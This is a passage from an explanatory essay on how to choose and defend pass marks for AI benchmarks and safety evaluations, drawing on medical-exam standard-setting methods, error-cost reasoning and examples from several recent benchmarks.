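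His three factors aren't all correlations, either. One is based on shares of tasks, another is an intraclass correlation, and the third is corrected for chance agreement. Like kappa in the earlier examples, the third falls as failures become rarer, so V(total) can drop by more than half even when no stage of the evaluation has become less accurate.

The available data don't fit the formula well. Caban estimates the first two factors for five benchmark configurations but doesn't compute a total for any of them. Most of the benchmarks use a fixed rule for scoring, such as a check of the final database, so there is no agreement between raters to measure. Such a rule can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. In Caban's example, a program that looks for the word "Paris" would accept an answer stating that Paris is not the capital of France.

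The task factor for τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, is 0.62 because an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The simulation factor comes from the retail tasks and is 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Multiplying the two factors would combine results from different parts of the benchmark.

The more basic problem for a pass mark is that the product doesn't show whether a scorer is too lenient or too strict. Scorers A and B from the earlier example would have nearly the same V(total), although A was too lenient and B too strict.

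Shifts in the failure rate have a direction and can be added together. If the mix of tasks lowers the measured rate by 3 percentage points, the simulated users lower it by 4 and the scorer raises it by 2, the result is 5 points too low. A task factor of 0.62 means that the wrong mix of tasks could shift a success or failure rate by at most 38 points, and might not shift it at all if the agent does equally well on every kind of task. Caban cites a study in which changing the language model that simulated the customer changed agents' success rates by up to 9 points, which could be enough on its own to decide many verdicts.

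An evaluator can measure how much simulation shifts the results by running the same tasks with simulated and real users. Caban suggests at least 50 tasks, but 50 are enough to detect only a large shift. If the two results differ on a fifth of the tasks, about equally often in each direction, the 95% interval for the shift is roughly ±12 points. With 500 tasks, it would be about ±4.

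## How should the pass mark itself be chosen?

Every correction described so far requires a pass mark that has already been chosen. A validity coefficient can't be used to choose one, because it measures how closely two sets of marks match, not how good a system needs to be. If the health chatbot's developer tightened the limit from 5% unsafe answers to 1%, the judge's correlation with the doctors would still be 0.74.

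*Standard setting*, a comparison of methods from medical education, cites Michael Kane's distinction between a standard and a passing score. The standard is the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable performance on the scale of true scores, while the passing score is a point on the scale of observed scores. For the chatbot, the standard is 5% unsafe answers, and the matching passing score on the judge's scale is 2.8%. The statistical test described earlier converts the standard into the passing score, but somebody still has to choose the standard. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls this choice a "complex policy-making process", not a mathematical technique.

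Examiners have nevertheless developed more than 30 methods for choosing a pass mark systematically. Two of the best known could work for AI systems if adapted.

### Imagining a borderline performer

*Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* describes how the Angoff method uses a panel of experts to set a pass mark. Each expert reads a question and estimates the probability that a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough, would answer it correctly. Experts who find this difficult imagine 100 such candidates and estimate how many would succeed. Each question's mark is the average of the experts' estimates, and the pass mark for the test is the sum of these marks. If the averages for three questions are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a candidate needs 1.8 out of 3, or 60%, to pass.

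The pass mark can depend heavily on who sits on the panel. In *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training*, five experts set a pass mark for trainees practising how to give surfactant, a drug that helps newborns breathe. Their average was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points. If that standard deviation describes the experts' individual marks, two panels of five would set pass marks at least 10 points apart about a third of the time.

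One reason for such differences is that experts may have very different ideas of a borderline candidate, as *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* points out. The problem is probably worse for AI. Students who can answer hard questions can usually answer easy ones, but a language model may solve a hard problem and then fail a simple one, so experts have no familiar picture of a borderline chatbot.

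Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Standard setting anchor statements*, propose asking experts how important it is to know the material in each question, instead of how difficult a borderline candidate would find the question. This suits a safety test better because a doctor can judge that advice about chest pain has to be right without guessing how often a barely adequate chatbot would get it right.

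### Sorting real work into two groups

The contrasting-groups method bases the pass mark on actual performances. In *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, instructors scored students' clinical skills on a checklist and also gave each student an overall verdict of pass or fail. The researchers plotted the distribution of checklist scores for each group and set the pass mark where the two curves crossed. The related borderline-group method sets the mark at the average score of the students whom the instructors considered borderline.

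Suppose doctors read 200 chatbot answers and find 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable. A judge has scored the same answers from 0 to 100. The acceptable answers average 80 and the unacceptable ones 60. The scores in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10, so the two curves cross at 70.

| Cut | Acceptable answers rejected | Unacceptable answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 7 | 31 |
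| 70 | 16 | 16 |
| 75 | 31 | 7 |
| 80 | 50 | 2 |

The correlation between the judge's scores and the doctors' verdicts is 0.71 whichever pass mark the evaluator picks. Adding ten points to every score would move the crossing from 70 to 80 without changing the correlation.

A cut at 70 gives the fewest errors in total, but it is the best choice only if the two groups are equally common in real use and the two errors are equally bad. With normal curves of equal width, the best cut in general is:

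best cut = 70 + 5 × ln[(cost of a wrong acceptance × share unacceptable) / (cost of a wrong rejection × share acceptable)]

The 5 is the squared standard deviation divided by the gap between the averages, or 100/20. If 90% of real answers are acceptable and the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the best cut falls to 59. If the share is still 90% but accepting a bad answer is ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the best cut rises back to about 70.5.

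Any mistakes the doctors made when sorting the answers carry over into the pass mark. The method also needs enough examples of both groups, which are easy to get for single answers but hard to get for whole systems, because few chatbots have a record that clearly shows them to be safe or unsafe.

### Human baselines and tolerable harm

An evaluator can also have qualified people take the test and set the pass mark at their result, but that result has sampling error too. If doctors answered 100 of the chatbot's prompts and gave 3 unsafe answers, the 95% interval for their failure rate would run from 1.0% to 8.5%, so a pass mark of 3% might be much stricter or much more lenient than ordinary practice. Testing the difference between the chatbot and the doctors on the same prompts is better because it accounts for the uncertainty in both results.

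The people who provide a human baseline should also work under realistic conditions. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules, and their average accuracy on drug-subsidy rules was 56%. No clinicians took the test, so Epstein says the result can't be called better or worse than clinical practice. In his experience as a general practitioner, prescribing software supplies most of the details of these subsidy rules, so a baseline from doctors working without it would be too low.

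A baseline shows what people achieve now, which may be worse than patients should accept. The alternative is to start from the amount of harm that would be tolerable:

highest acceptable failure rate = tolerable injuries per year / (answers per year × injuries per unsafe answer)

Suppose the chatbot gives a million answers a year, one unsafe answer in 1,000 injures somebody, and the developer considers ten injuries a year the most it could justify. The limit on the share of answers that are unsafe is then 10/(1,000,000 × 0.001), or 1%. If one unsafe answer in 200 caused an injury, the limit would be 0.2%. Before release, developers will rarely have a good estimate of how often unsafe answers cause injuries, but they have to state one to use the formula, so other people can dispute it. The tolerable number of injuries also depends on what users would do without the chatbot.

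### How AI benchmarks choose their cuts

*BankerToolBench* uses an automated verifier to score each deliverable between 0 and 1 against a long marking scheme written by bankers. To find out what score is good enough, the researchers collected 172 ratings from 21 bankers, who judged how close each deliverable was to being ready to send to their boss. Nobody gave the top rating, "sendable as-is", so "needs light edits" counted as acceptable.

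The researchers then chose the cut with the highest relative risk, which is the acceptable share of work at or above the cut divided by the acceptable share of work below it. The best cut was 0.8, and work at or above it was 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as work below it. For comparison, a second banker was 3.68 times as likely to accept work that the first had accepted as work that the first had rejected.

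Tying the score to expert acceptance makes sense, but relative risk is a poor way to choose the cut. In the contrasting-groups example, relative risk is 5 at the sensible cut of 70 but 64 at a cut of 50, which would accept 84% of the unacceptable answers. The ratio is so high at 50 because almost no acceptable answers score below it. Relative risk did not lead to such a bad cut on the bankers' data, but it doesn't ensure that 0.8 balances the two errors.

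A high ratio also doesn't make the pass rate accurate. GPT-5.4, the best model tested, passed 16% of tasks. If its work followed the 3.35 ratio and 16% of it really was acceptable, about 39% of the work above the cut would be acceptable and 12% of the work below it. Most of the work that passed would then be unacceptable, and most of the acceptable work would have failed. The researchers consider the cut accurate because it predicts a banker's rating almost as well as another banker does, but the bankers often disagreed about which work was acceptable. The 3.35 is probably a little too high, because it was calculated from the same ratings that were used to choose the cut.

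Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EVERYDAY BENCH*, tested AI agents on 77 everyday jobs such as planning trips and comparing products. An agent passes a job if its weighted score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3 out of 5. On the five-point scale, 85% is an average of 4.25, which the researchers describe as better than "good". This explains what the cut demands, though not why a user would be satisfied with 4.25 but not with 4. To their credit, they also recalculated the pass rates for other cuts:

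| Cut | Pass rate, 19 combinations of model and agent software | Pass rate, Claude Opus 5.5 | Rank correlation with the 85% results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 85.7% | 0.97 |
| 80% | 44.1% | 75.3% | 0.98 |
| 85% | 31.7% | 54.5% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 18.4% | 33.8% | 0.94 |
| 95% | 7.4% | 11.7% | 0.87 |

The cut hardly affects which systems come first, so the benchmark is fairly safe for ranking. But the cut has a large effect on whether a system is judged good enough. A buyer who wanted an agent to complete half of the jobs would accept Claude Opus 5.5 with a cut of 85% and reject it with a cut of 90%. The judge's kappa with human markers is 0.628 in every row, compared with 0.642 between two people.

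According to the table, moving the cut by one point near 85% changes the overall pass rate by about 2.5 points, so a judge that scored every job two points too high would raise the pass rate by about 5 points. Scores can also change over time. Huang and colleagues check claims against live web pages, and when they marked the same finished work again 30 days later, its average score had fallen from 69.0% to 61.4%.

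Some benchmarks also make certain requirements mandatory, because an average can hide a serious fault. In *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built web applications. An application succeeds only if it runs and every core task meets all its mandatory criteria and at least 80% of its criteria overall. One finance dashboard averaged 90% across its tasks but still failed, because it missed a mandatory criterion. When a user entered a transfer of −5, it dropped the minus sign and prompted the user to confirm a payment of $5.

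On the 30 problems that Qiao and colleagues used to choose the pass mark, the average success rate was 58% with a pass mark of 0.75, 51% with 0.80 and 45% with 0.90. The automated judge's scores on the same problems had a correlation of 0.81 with human scores. That is high enough to meet most minimums for accepting a judge, but it is no reason to prefer any of the three success rates. The judge also scored an average of 3.6 points too high on a 100-point scale.

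For 87% of the core tasks, a cut of 0.80 requires an application to satisfy every criterion, because there are too few criteria to allow a miss. With four criteria, for example, missing one leaves 75%, which fails. Requiring every criterion magnifies a strict judge's errors. A judge that wrongly failed 5% of satisfied criteria, each independently, would reject 46% of perfect applications that had to satisfy twelve. Qiao and colleagues compared the judge with people on single criteria and average scores, and acknowledge that they have not yet validated its verdicts on whole applications.

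They did fix the cut before running the main test on 70 other problems, so they couldn't choose it to suit the main results. Like the cuts in the other two benchmarks, it determines whether one piece of work is acceptable. A buyer still needs a second number, the share of a system's work that must be acceptable.

### A result close to the mark

AusClinBench has a pass mark for whole systems. Each of its 142 questions has one correct answer, and a program checks the model's answers against a key. It uses no raters or language-model judge, so its scores contain no rater noise or judge bias, and the published interval covers only sampling error.

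Epstein wrote the decision rule before running any model. Models fail if the leading model's whole 95% interval is below the mark, and pass if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes the mark, the result is undecided and the test needs more questions. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly (92.7%), with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%.

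Epstein raised the mark from 90% to 95% after seeing results, arguing that an error rate of one in ten is too high for rules that decide a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. He calls 95% his own judgement, not a standard. He also discloses that a verdict of "models fail" would keep the project going and that raising the mark made this verdict easier to reach. The change did not affect the outcome, because the interval includes both 90% and 95%. But readers can't tell whether someone raised a mark for clinical reasons or to get a result, which is a good reason to fix it in advance.

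Even without raters, the verdict depends on one expert's judgement, because Epstein wrote all the answer keys. One key relied on a 2017 review that a 2020 guideline had superseded, so the program marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current answer. Correcting the key raised the leading model's score from 126 to 127. If two of those 127 answers turned out to match wrong keys, the interval would run from 85.3% to 94.9%, and the verdict would change to "models fail".

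### What each error costs

An evaluator who must give a verdict can choose the margin by comparing the costs of the two errors. Passing a system is the better choice if the expected cost of a false pass is lower than the expected cost of a false fail. This is true when:

probability that the system misses the mark < cost of a false fail / (cost of a false pass + cost of a false fail)

Suppose the limit is a 10% failure rate and the estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, roughly what PPI++ achieved with 500 labels in the worked case. If the evaluator had no prior reason to expect the system to pass or fail, the margins are:

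| A false pass costs, relative to a false fail | Highest acceptable chance that the system misses the mark | Highest estimate that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 10.0% |
| 4 times as much | 20% | 9.2% |
| 19 times as much | 5% | 8.4% |
| 99 times as much | 1% | 7.7% |
| 999 times as much | 0.1% | 6.9% |

The customary 5% risk of a false pass therefore makes sense if a false pass is about 19 times as serious as a false fail. That may be reasonable for a health chatbot, but it would be far too lenient for a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and too strict for an agent that drafts meeting notes. When a false fail is the more serious error, the margin changes sign, and a system should pass even if its estimate is slightly worse than the limit.

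Nobody can measure these costs precisely, but even a large change in their ratio has little effect on the margin. Raising the cost ratio from 19 to 99 lowers the highest passing estimate by only 0.7 points. If earlier systems of the same kind usually failed to meet the pass mark, the evaluator should require a larger margin than the table gives.

### The case for "undecided"

A test that can only pass or fail a system gives the same result to one that clearly fails and one that the evaluator has barely tested. The next table applies Epstein's rule, with a pass mark of 95% and 137 questions, to systems whose true accuracy is known. The rule gives a pass for at least 136 correct answers, a fail for 125 or fewer, and neither for scores in between.

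| True accuracy | Fail | Undecided | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 27% | Practically 0% |
| 95% | 4% | 95% | 1% |
| 97% | Less than 1% | 92% | 8% |
| 99% | Practically 0% | 40% | 60% |

A system that is right 97% of the time should pass, but its result will usually be undecided. Reporting that result as a fail would lead the developer to work on the system when the evaluator should improve the test. Epstein estimates that if the leading system kept scoring 92.7%, the test would need about 350 questions to show that the system falls short of 95%.

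The losses also determine how wide the undecided range should be. Suppose the loss is 19 units for a false pass, 1 for a false fail, and half a unit for further testing that will settle the matter. More testing is then worthwhile when the chance that the system misses the mark is between 2.6% and 50%. With the 10% limit and the same standard error as before, the system passes if its estimate is at most 8.1%, fails if it is above 10%, and is otherwise undecided.

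Adding questions until the result is favourable makes a wrong decision more likely. If an evaluator adds questions in five equal batches and checks a 95% interval after each, the chance that at least one interval excludes the true accuracy rises from 5% for a single check to about 14%. Epstein acknowledges that his rule has no maximum number of questions and doesn't correct for repeated checks. An evaluator can fix the maximum in advance and use wider intervals, such as 99% intervals for five checks.

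The rule also has to specify how to treat a system while its result is undecided. In a safety test, an undecided system should stay unreleased or have restrictions on its use. In a dangerous-capability test, the developer should treat an undecided model as having the capability. Without such a default, a developer could avoid a fail by running a test too small to give a clear result.

### Marks for developers and regulators

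At least one frontier developer has published numerical thresholds that depend on automated scoring. Anthropic, for example, uses a threshold of 0.80 on two long pathogen tasks as a warning, but doesn't rely on it alone. The threshold can therefore be less precise, since a model that scores 0.79 still gets human scrutiny. MLCommons lets the automated result determine the grade, with a 0.1% limit for Excellent.

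Epstein proposes that regulators set such marks too. Australia's medicines regulator restricts certain medicines to ingredients on an approved list, and he suggests treating the AI model as an ingredient of a clinical product. A model would have to reach a minimum accuracy on local rules and stay within a maximum rate of confident errors, meaning wrong answers given when the model could have declined to answer. He says this would require independently reviewed answer keys, a body that keeps the questions secret and retests models, and a threshold set before anyone sees the results.

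The choice between the two marks can change which model passes. In his results, Kimi K2.6 answered 61.8% of the questions correctly, made confident errors on 23.5%, and declined the rest. The August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 69.3% correctly but made confident errors on 29.9%. If the regulator required 65% accuracy, only DeepSeek would pass, and if it allowed at most 25% confident errors, only Kimi would. The limit on confident errors makes more sense for a product that sends declined questions to a doctor, and the accuracy mark makes more sense for one that leaves the user without an answer.
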